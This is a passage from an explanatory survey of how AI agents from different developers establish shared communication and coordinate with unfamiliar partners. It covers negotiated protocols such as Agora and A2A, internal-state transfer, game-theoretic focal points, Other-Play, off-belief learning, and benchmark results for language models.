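Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, combined the two in a system called Agora:

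1. Two agents begin by exchanging messages in English.
2. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they negotiate a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of a message format and what its parts mean.
3. Each agent's language model can write a short program, or routine, to handle its side of the exchange.
4. Later messages include a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the document's text, which identifies the format. A receiver that lacks the document can download it and check that the fingerprint matches.
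5. If a routine fails, the agents go back to English.

This comes close to what Gmytrasiewicz had in mind, except that the agents can use English to discuss their new vocabulary.

In one demonstration, an agent running Meta's Llama 3 asked another running OpenAI's GPT-4o for weather forecasts. They agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that a reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the conditions. Negotiating the format and writing routines to handle it cost 4.3 cents, while each exchange in English cost 2 cents on average, so the format paid for itself by the third request.

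A larger demonstration had 100 agents: 85 made requests and 15 provided services such as taxis and food delivery. They ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and used different kinds of database. A thousand requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in English alone. The agents also formed chains of services without anyone designing the whole process. For example, a restaurant's agent would ask a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent would check the traffic with a third agent.

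This is direct evidence that models of different families can work out a format together. But the researchers told the agents where to find one another and which agents to connect to. Agora also requires every message to travel over HTTPS, the web's ordinary secure connection, and to arrive in JSON, a text format for labelled data. No agent had a reason to mislead another. A matching hash proves that both sides have the same document, but their routines may still interpret it differently. One might take "date" to mean the date in London and the other the date where the customer lives, and the agents would need some form of sensing to notice the difference.

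### What published protocols settle

Agora leaves most decisions to the agents, whereas the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard settles more of them in advance. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts A2A, Google published the standard in April 2025, IBM's rival protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026.

An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a request. The reply can be a simple message or a *task*, which continues to run after the first response (Dougherty, 2026, *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*). Identifiers link messages about the same piece of work. The standard does not describe what happens inside either agent, so each can use any model or software. A2A often works alongside the Model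 Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and databases.

A2A thus provides a channel and the outer layer of a code, but does much less to establish shared concepts. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the request "Book a flight to Springfield". A protocol can deliver this message intact without establishing whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. They compared the specifications of 18 protocols and found that 12 fully supported a defined message structure, but only A2A, Agora and PXP explicitly supported clarifying questions. They rated A2A's support for verifying results as partial and found none in MCP. These ratings cover only the specifications, so an agent may still fail to notice that it should ask a clarifying question even when the protocol supports it.

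Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into the remaining gaps when they used A2A for some of the agents behind their internal assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that they valued the agent cards most. A customer could add an agent whose source code Eon would never see, and the assistant would use the card's description of the agent's skills to decide when to use it.

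But "active customer" could mean different things to different teams and regions, so the right answer depended on who was asking. A2A had no standard place to record that, so the engineers put it in an identifier meant for tracking conversations. This worked because Eon controlled both ends. They also wrote an extension that let an answer carry enough information about its origin for someone else to check it. An outside agent would not have known about either arrangement. The engineers said they would still choose A2A again.

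It is hard to tell how widely companies use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and live use in finance and supply chains, but an organisation can support a standard without relying on it. Dougherty, who recommends A2A, wrote in September 2026 that usage remained low and that advanced systems with several agents still ran on a single machine. In November, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that 5 out of 22 AI firms used it.

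### Passing internal states directly

Before a language model produces a word, it represents the text so far as lists of numbers. The numbers in its intermediate layers are *activations*. It also keeps some of them in a *cache* so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new word. Other models produce an *embedding*, a single list of numbers that summarises a passage. When one model writes a sentence to another, much of this information is lost, and the receiving model has to compute its own numbers from the words. Sending the numbers directly could avoid both the loss and the extra computation.

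Separately trained models can decode each other's messages incorrectly because they do not use the same coordinates. Suppose one model represents north as (1, 0) and east as (0, 1), and another represents north as (0, 1) and east as (−1, 0). If the first sends (0, 1) for east, the second will decode it as north. The mapping (*x*, *y*) → (−*y*, *x*) converts the first model's vectors for both directions into the second's. If the mapping is linear, these two pairs are enough to find it. It also works for north-east, which neither pair included, provided that both models place north-east between north and east.

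Real models use thousands of coordinates, but the principle is the same. Engineers can run both models on the same texts and train a mapping *f* to minimise the average of

‖*f*(*x*) − *y*‖²

where *x* is the first model's representation of a text and *y* is the second's. A linear mapping between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions already has almost 17 million adjustable numbers. More flexible mappings can correct more complicated differences but may need more examples.

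The method depends on the models organising information in similar ways, and Toquebiau and colleagues found some evidence of this in their hunting agents. In every run they examined, the agents that had learned words arranged their internal representations of north, south, east and west around a central point, with north-east between north and east. The best of the learned numerical codes had a much less orderly arrangement. Agents that have learned a common language therefore seem better suited to this kind of mapping, although the researchers did not try to build such a mapping.

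Two systems from 2025 apply the idea to language models. *vec2vec* translates embeddings from one model's space into another's without paired examples. Like the unsupervised translation of whale communication, it relies on the two sides having a similar overall structure. *Cache-to-Cache* trains an extra network to convert one model's cache and merge it with another's, leaving both models unchanged. Its developers reported that answers were more accurate than when the first model wrote text for the second, and came sooner because the first model no longer had to write anything out.

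A message with more information is not always better. In one of Toquebiau and colleagues' comparisons, agents that broadcast everything they saw performed worse than agents that sent short descriptions, probably because the receivers had to learn which parts of the broadcasts mattered.

A cache is also bulky. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes per number, produces about 131 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token document takes up a few kilobytes as text and 131 megabytes as a cache. This may be acceptable within a data centre but much less so across the internet. Both developers must also give access to their models' internals, which companies that sell access only through text interfaces do not normally allow.

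### Cost, generality and legibility

| Method | What the systems must share first | Main cost | Range of subjects | Can people read the messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated vocabulary | A channel, a bargaining procedure and compatible kinds of knowledge | Negotiating and translating | Whatever the agents add | Yes, if they record the definitions |
| Jointly learned code | A training process | Training, after which messages are very short | Mostly the training task | Usually not |
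| English | Training on human text | Running a large model for every message | Almost anything | Yes |
| English with negotiated formats | English and a message standard | Setting up each format, after which messages are cheap | Almost anything | Yes, with the protocol document |
| Internal states | Access to both models and a trained mapping | Training the mapping and moving large amounts of data | Potentially broad | No |

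The setup work also grows with the number of partners. Ten models that exchange internal states through separate one-way mappings need 90 mappings. Converting to and from one common space reduces this to 20, but developers then have to agree on that space as a standard, and someone has to maintain it. With a jointly learned code, each newcomer has to train with agents that already use it. Two language models can start in English without this preparation.

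English is therefore the most practical starting point for systems from different developers, and Agora's demonstrations suggest that agents can make their exchanges cheaper over time. Learned codes and internal states make more sense when one organisation controls all the models and they repeat the same kind of exchange very often. That organisation would also have to accept messages its own staff cannot read, and a later section discusses the risks. With a negotiated format, anyone who has read the protocol document can check any message that uses it.

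## How should an agent act with a partner it has never met?

Agents that share English and a message format may still have to act before they can exchange a message. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor must each move to one side immediately, and if they come from different companies, neither has had a chance to learn which side the other usually takes. Each robot's only goal is to get past, so this is a pure coordination game.

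### Options that stand out

People do surprisingly well at games like this. In one of the informal experiments Schelling reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), people wrote down a positive whole number and tried to match an unseen partner. About two-fifths chose 1. People who had nobody to match wrote down a large variety of numbers, as Janssen (1997) recounts in *Focal Points*. The number 1 stands out because it is the smallest, whereas many numbers could be somebody's favourite.

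Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, describe more of Schelling's results. When people had to split 100 objects into two piles the same way as a partner, more than 75% made two piles of 50, although there were 101 possible divisions. On a three-by-three grid, most people picked the central square. A four-by-four grid has no central square, and people tended to pick the top-left corner.

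The economists Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later ran controlled experiments to measure the probability that two participants, picked at random, would give the same answer. If participants chose randomly among *n* possible answers, this would be 1/*n*. Janssen gives the probability as 0.80 for naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. Participants who did not need to match anyone agreed much less often, so people who want to match must do more than say the first thing that comes to mind. They may predict what will come to their partner's mind, or look for a rule that would single out one answer if both used it.

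Zuckerman and colleagues turned such rules into a procedure that a program can follow:

- *Centrality* favours the option in the middle.
- *Extremeness* favours the largest, smallest or tallest option.
- *Firstness* favours the nearest option or the first on a list.
- *Singularity*, or uniqueness, favours an option that differs from the rest.

They apply the rules to the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13, giving each number one point for each way it stands out. The number 100 gets three points because it is in the middle, is the largest and is the only three-digit number. 15, 8 and 13 get two points each, and 18 gets none, so the program picks 100. But another designer could reasonably give double weight to first place and ignore the number of digits. Then 15 would get three points and 100 only two, and the two programs would pick different numbers.

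Zuckerman and colleagues wanted to match human partners, so they used a learning program to set the weights from people's choices. Two AI systems could also match each other by both aiming at the choice of a typical person. Language models may do something similar without special training, because they have learned from so much human writing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether different models converge on the options that people find prominent.

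An option can also stand out to one player but not the other. Janssen describes an example from the economist Michael Bacharach, in which two players win a prize if they pick the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that some players will miss. A player who sees only the colours should pick a yellow block, which gives a 1/2 chance of matching a partner who does the same.

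A player who notices the grain has to consider the probability *v* that the partner will notice it too. If everyone who notices the wavy block picks it, this player matches the partner with probability *v*. If everyone goes by colour, the probability is 1/2. Picking the wavy block is therefore better only if *v* is more than 1/2. Similarly, a robot with a heat camera should not choose the warmest box unless it expects its partner to have a heat camera too.

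### When the options have no common names

These rules fail if the players do not describe their options in the same way. Suppose two radios have to choose the same channel from several equally good ones, but each radio numbers the channels in its own order. "Channel 1" then means a different channel to each radio. After every attempt, however, each radio can detect which channel the other used.

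Crawford and Haller (1990) built a theory of repeated games of this kind in *Learning How to Cooperate*. Goyal and Janssen (1996) set out its assumptions in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* If a player cannot tell two actions apart, it must treat them alike, so it chooses each with equal probability in the first round. Players in identical positions must also follow the same strategy. But both players remember earlier rounds, and this history can let them tell some actions apart.

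With two channels, the radios match in the first round half the time. If they miss and then both stay, or both move to the partner's channel, they miss again, like the sender and receiver who kept switching codes at the same moment. The best they can do is each toss a coin to choose a channel every round until they match. This takes two rounds on average. No number of rounds guarantees a match, but the chance of still failing after ten is 1 in 1,024.

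With three channels, the radios match in the first round only a third of the time. If they miss, they have used two different channels, leaving exactly one that neither has used. Since both radios would do the same thing, staying put or copying the partner would fail again. If both go to the unused channel, they are certain to match in the second round. The average is 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 1⅔ rounds, so matching is easier with three channels than with two.

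Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, worked out the best possible results for every number of options:

| Options | Average rounds to match | Rounds that guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

With an odd number of options, the players can keep moving to options that neither has tried until only one remains, but with an even number they may use up all the options in pairs. For seven options, the two figures in the table come from different strategies, so players who want the guarantee would be slower on average.

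More options hardly slow the players down. After a miss, each player can toss a coin to decide whether to keep its choice or copy its partner's. They match if one keeps and the other copies, which happens half the time. With *m* options, they therefore need an average of 1 + 2(1 − 1/*m*) = 3 − 2/*m* rounds to match, which is less than three however large *m* is.

### Creating and following precedents

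Once the players have matched, they can use that success as a precedent and repeat it. A precedent is a focal point that comes from the players' own history, so it requires no common culture. Crawford and Haller found that players may even try to create a precedent early on by taking actions when another action would have done at least as well whatever the partner did.

For example, suppose two radios have 1,000 channels to choose from, and each can also stay silent for a round, which cannot produce a match. If both transmit in the first round, they will almost certainly miss. They then have to choose between the two used channels, and will miss about two rounds in all on average. If only one transmits, both can use its channel in the second round. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit, and they start again whenever both stay silent, they miss about 1⅔ rounds on average. A radio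 that stays silent gives up a small chance of an immediate match for a better chance of a precedent both can follow.

Goyal and Janssen object that following a precedent is itself a convention. After two players with two options have matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both plans work equally well, so a rational player can't tell from the success alone which one its partner will follow. Focal points have a similar problem when there are only two options. If one railway station stands out, players can also identify the other as the one that doesn't. With three options, a match singles out one and leaves the other two interchangeable, so only repeating is sure to work. Goyal and Janssen accept that rational players could work this out without a convention.

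Players who try to repeat a successful choice may disagree about what counts as repeating it. Two scheduling programs might meet at 9 o'clock, which one records as "9 o'clock" and the other as "the first free slot". If the first free slot the next day is at 10, both will repeat what they did and miss each other. Engineers could easily build in a rule such as "repeat the same clock time", but then the agents would share a small convention from the start, and repeating past successes would only explain how they build larger conventions on top of it.

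### The lever game and Other-Play

Crawford and Haller's players work out a strategy from the rules of the game, whereas most game-playing AI systems learn one by trial and error. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how such systems should train for partners they have not met. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. In their version of the problem, several designers can all adopt the same learning method but cannot agree on particular strategies. They give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic.

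A simple game illustrates the difficulty of coordinating with a partner one has never met. Two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. The players have no common names for the levers.

In self-play, two copies of an agent match by chance more often on one of the levers that pay 1, and the reward reinforces that choice until they make it every time and score 1. A separate training run will probably end on a different lever. Agents from two separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the lever that pays 0.9, which both can identify because it is the only one with that payoff. Self-play does not find this solution because 0.9 is a worse score than 1 during training.

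Other-Play changes the training so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine equal levers but must leave the tenth alone. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected score *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-Play maximises

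average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))

where *φ* is a symmetry picked at random. In practice, the software shuffles the labels separately for each agent before every training game. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its partner only one time in nine, while an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever matches every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffling to test language models, which could otherwise converge on an arbitrary number.

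Avoiding options that require players to split up or break a tie can be sensible in larger teams too. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Identical robots with no way to decide which of them should choose *b* would have to randomize. If each chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only 39% of the time, so they do better with *a*. The paper proves that when all players receive the same payoff, the best strategy that identical players can share is a Nash equilibrium, so no single robot gains by doing something else.

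The right choice in the lever game also depends on how many times the same two players will meet. Over many rounds, they could search for a matching lever among the nine and then stay with it. By Kuusisto and Rönnholm's formula, they would miss about 1.8 rounds on average while searching, whereas the 0.9 lever scores 0.1 less than a match on one of the nine in every round. Searching is better from about 18 rounds onwards.

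The best lever also depends on the partners. Suppose a fraction *f* of them use Other-Play and the rest use self-play. The 0.9 lever scores 0.9*f* on average and any other lever scores (1 − *f*)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better when more than about 11% of partners use Other-Play. If none of them do, an agent that uses Other-Play will score zero.

Other-Play has more serious weaknesses. Its designers have to specify the symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on telling symmetrical things apart. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and exchange hints about colour or number. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play prevents an agent from using "red" and "blue" as different code words. But *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code treats all the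 colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't disrupt it.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a problem in the theory behind Other-Play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best method for designers to agree on, but their proof assumed that it always has a single best solution. Suppose two players try to pick the same lever in each of two rounds, and the two levers are equal. They should choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and Other-Play scores these plans equally. One training run may learn to repeat and another to switch, so players from the two runs would pick different levers in the second round after matching in the first. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same difficulty about precedents.

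Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a shared rule for choosing between tied solutions, and proved that the result is optimal. They found this unsatisfactory because designers who can agree on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule can also agree on conventions in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. They propose instead letting designers share only general ideas about training, not code, settings or random seeds.

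### Reading a partner's past actions

In longer games, an agent must also interpret its partner's actions. If a Hanabi player says that a card is green, the card is certainly green. The hint may also mean that the card is safe to play, but only if both players follow that convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that starts from the certain information and adds further inferences in a fixed order.

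The method starts with a simple policy *π*₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy *π*₁. At each step, the agent estimates the likely state of the world as if *π*₀ had taken all the past actions. It then chooses the action with the highest expected score, assuming *π*₁ will take all the future ones. A random player's choices do not depend on its private information, so the agent cannot infer anything about that information from them and relies only on facts that the rules of the game make certain. But it expects its partner to act sensibly from now on, so it will still take an action just to show the partner a useful fact.

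Hu, Lerer and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself. Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can end it for 0.5.

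Self-play agents learn to signal with the bulb, but half use "on" to mean dog and half use it to mean cat. Two strangers therefore score either 10 or −10, averaging about zero. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as if Alice had switched it at random. He considers a cat and a dog equally likely, so he takes the 0.5 for not guessing. Alice does best by removing the barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which scores 10 − 5 = 5. This works with any partner who can tell a cat from a dog.

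An older approach would train Alice to respond as well as possible to a partner who always acts at random. She would then end the game and take the 1, because there is no point in giving up reward to show the pet to a partner who will ignore it. Off-belief learning avoids this by treating only past actions as random.

Designers can repeat the procedure with *π*₁ in place of the random policy to get a second level, then a third and so on. A second-level agent assumes that its partner has been acting sensibly. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that, for a given starting policy and a fixed degree of randomness in the agent's choices, each level has only one solution, so in theory separate training runs always arrive at the same policy. Their runs in the pet game nevertheless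 began to diverge at higher levels, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them accurately.

The proof covers only games in which players take turns. If two players choose levers at the same time, there are no past actions to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as if it moved first, but the result may depend on which player they pick, so they would have to agree on the choice.

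First-level agents also never form a convention, however long they play together, because they treat every past signal as random. Suppose the pet game lasted 100 rounds and both players saw the result of each. A first-level pair would pay for the barrier every time and earn 500 in total. A pair that tried the bulb would average zero in the first round, but could learn from the result how to read the bulb and then earn 10 in each later round, for a total of 990. Higher levels contain conventions, but the agents learn them during training and do not work them out with a new partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that people often develop conventions during a game, and say that getting agents to do so will require fundamentally new methods.

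### Training with varied partners

Other-Play and off-belief learning are meant to steer every designer's agents to the same solution. Designers can instead expect partners to have their own conventions and train an agent with many different partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of producing these partners. The simplest is to train agents separately and keep copies from different stages of training, so that the main agent also meets unskilled partners. Other methods mix random actions into the partners' behaviour or train in many versions of the environment.

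Some methods reward varied behaviour, which they measure by its entropy. If an agent chooses action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

During training, an agent normally stops exploring once it finds something that works. A small bonus for entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, keeps it trying alternatives. An agent that always chooses the same one of four actions has zero entropy, and one that chooses all four equally often has two bits. In self-play the agent's partner also keeps trying alternatives, so the agent sees a wider range of behaviour and has less reason to depend on one exact sequence of signals. Designers can also apply the bonus to a whole population. If four agents each repeat a single action, and no two repeat the same one, each agent has zero entropy but the population has two bits.

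Random behaviour is not much like following a different convention. A robot whose partner makes occasional random moves may learn to leave more room for mistakes, but this won't prepare it for a partner that always passes on the left. Random actions can also disrupt long tasks. An agent that acts at random one time in ten will finish a 20-step task without a random action only about 12% of the time.

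A training population may also miss most of the conventions that strangers could use. Kang and colleagues tested four agents that had to reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 4! = 24 ways. Four earlier diversity methods did well in self-play but poorly in cross-play. Their own method, state blocking, penalises the training partners for entering certain situations, so they have to find other ways to do the task. It did much better in this test, but the number of possible assignments grows as fast as the number of conventions in the signalling game, and with ten agents a training population could include only a tiny fraction of them.

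In a game that lasts one round, training with a complete set of partners is not enough. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do as well as possible with self-play partners in the lever game would choose at random among the nine levers with a reward of 1, so it would match its partner only one time in nine. Varied training partners help more in longer games, where an agent can learn to watch its partner and adapt.

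*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains an agent to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner that is often out of sight. The agent uses what it has seen so far to estimate where the partner is, what the partner will do next and what it tends to do over longer periods. This should work best with a partner that has settled habits. If the partner is also adapting, the estimates may be out of date by the time the agent acts on them.

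## How well do current models coordinate with strangers?

Other-Play and off-belief learning train networks only on the game they will play. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they play any game, so the same options may already stand out to two models from rival companies. Four recent studies tested how much this helps them coordinate. In some games the models scored less than they would have by always choosing the safe option, and in others they outscored pairs of people.

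### Matching answers without a message

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests more than 20 models on the multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each city had 14 questions, each asked with three different instructions. Players simply choose an option under "pick", predict a partner's choice under "guess", and score under "coordinate" only if both give the same answer.

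The researchers measured agreement with the *coordination index*, which is the probability that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose ten people answer the question above, and seven say Saturday night, two say Friday lunchtime and one says Monday morning. The index is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or 0.49. Multiplying it by the number of options, which is five here, gives 2.4 and allows comparison between questions with different numbers of options. On this scale, random answers score about 1, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

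The table gives the average normalised scores for people, for three of Meta's Llama models taken together, and for two of Alibaba's Qwen models taken together.

| Instruction | Amsterdam: people | Amsterdam: Llama | Amsterdam: Qwen | Nottingham: people | Nottingham: Llama | Nottingham: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
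| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models score higher than people in most rows of the table, but I think the difference between columns is more informative. People hardly agree at all when they have no reason to, and their scores rise by 0.7 to 1.0 when they need to match. The models' scores rise by only 0.15 to 0.3, because related models have similar habits and already agree on most of what they match on. When the two families were pooled with OpenAI's GPT-oss models, the models stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better in Nottingham.

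Individual questions help explain this. On the question about days, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when they had to match each other's answers, while the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 or 1981, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

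The models scored higher with a "culture" prompt, which told each model that it was in a particular city, such as Nottingham, and that its partner was a person from the same city. On the question about days, they then nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 under "coordinate", so two answers matched about 95% of the time. Across all the questions, the mixed group of models equalled or passed the human scores in both cities. But the standard prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the new prompt changed the supposed partner as well as the advice. It also works only if both models' developers use it.

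The culture prompt did not help with the American states. A different prompt, which recommended choosing the option least like the others, led almost every model to pick Ontario, the only Canadian option. With that prompt, the models scored 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as the human score of 2.88. A person and a model would still usually have failed to match, because the person would have chosen Florida and the model Ontario.

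More reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models either. The researchers ran them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and scores sometimes fell as effort rose. The longer explanations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Most of the main results come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the newest models would do.

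### Dividing discs on the Bargaining Table

The same study included a mixed-motive game called the Bargaining Table. Two players each have a square on a 9 by 9 board, and discs with different values lie around them. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

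With *k* discs, the players can agree on who gets every disc in 2^*k* ways, all of which are Nash equilibria. One board has five discs worth 12 points in total, so it has 32 equilibria. Giving each disc to the nearer player splits this board's points 6 to 6. If one player follows this rule and the other claims everything, they disagree about discs worth 6 points. The greedy player then gets 4.8 points and the other loses 1.2. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4.

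The GPT-oss models played against choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. The larger model averaged 28.5 points and the people 32.0. The smaller model also averaged 28.5, but the people matched with it averaged only 18.8. The larger model disagreed with people less often, which mostly benefited the people. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff lowered the larger model's average to 27.3 and the smaller one's to 25.3. Players here make only one move, without communicating, and a later section covers models that can bargain.

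### Two "natural" meanings for one light

The pet game from the previous section, usually called Cat and Dog, shows more clearly how a pair of models can fail. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can signal the animal with the light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees the pair a total of 5.

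If Bob guesses, and Alice thinks he will read the light as she intends with probability *p*, signalling earns an average of

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is more than 5 only if *p* is greater than 3/4. With a stranger and no convention, *p* is about 1/2, so Alice should remove the wall.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models on this game and eight other very small ones. In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and it considered taking the safe 5 points. It then argued that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" would mean cat, and switched on the light. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention, reasoning that a light is an active warning. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points.

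Gemini used its own code consistently, so it could coordinate with itself. Several other models couldn't, because they switched on the light whichever animal they saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice, but only about 5% of the time when told that Bob was an identical copy. It then acted as though the two copies had a convention, but they had none, and it turned on the light for both animals.

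The researchers also asked models to write a complete program for both roles in a single attempt. These programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Many programs put the signals and the animals in order, often alphabetically, and matched them up, but they used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which put "off" first and made it mean cat. A German description would cause more mismatches, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

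Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models at high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. More reasoning made all three at least somewhat more likely to remove it. It made the smaller GPT-5 mini less likely to do so, and that model's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort.

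### Agreeing on a principle in advance

The researchers proposed that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short statement of general principles to include in every agent's prompt. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent convention could replace its signal, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. This is close to what Other-Play achieves by shuffling labels, but the agent has to recognise the symmetry itself.

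Giving the models the definition worked very well in Cat and Dog. All 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games each. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the definition, but every game scored 5 with it. Examples of good play from three other games helped much less.

The definition can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, with levers in place of animals, a pair can learn from early results what the signals mean. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points out of a possible 100 without the definition, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With the definition, both averaged 50, because they gave up points for the safe option in every round. First-level off-belief learning has the same weakness.

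Some tasks require an arbitrary choice. In a game called Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, and a collapse deducts 1,000 points. One agent has to go first, but nothing in the game determines which. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score rose from −150 to −16, so collapses must have become much rarer. But the share of games counted as failures rose from 14% to 30%, because the agents often waited for each other.

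The definition helped agents that wrote programs much less, except in Cat and Dog and one other game. An automated search produced a shorter version, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten definition did, but gains were only modest when different models were paired. Neither version improved scores in a reduced form of Hanabi.

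### When the agents can talk

If Alice could speak to Bob, she could tell him which animal she saw. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversation solves the problem. They gave two agents different maps of the same 6 by 6 maze. Each map hid about half the squares, but together the maps showed every square. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but had to agree on every move.

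Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. Almost all did worse when two copies of the model each had one partial map than when a single copy had both. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones.

In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates such as (1, 2), but one read them as row then column and the other as column then row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same either way, so the first messages did not reveal the mistake. This resembles Juba and Sudan's example of a dictionary with "left" and "right" swapped, except that the walls of the maze could eventually expose the error.

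In mixed pairs, scores depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. A score of 1 meant that the pair reached the goal, with partial credit for getting closer. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

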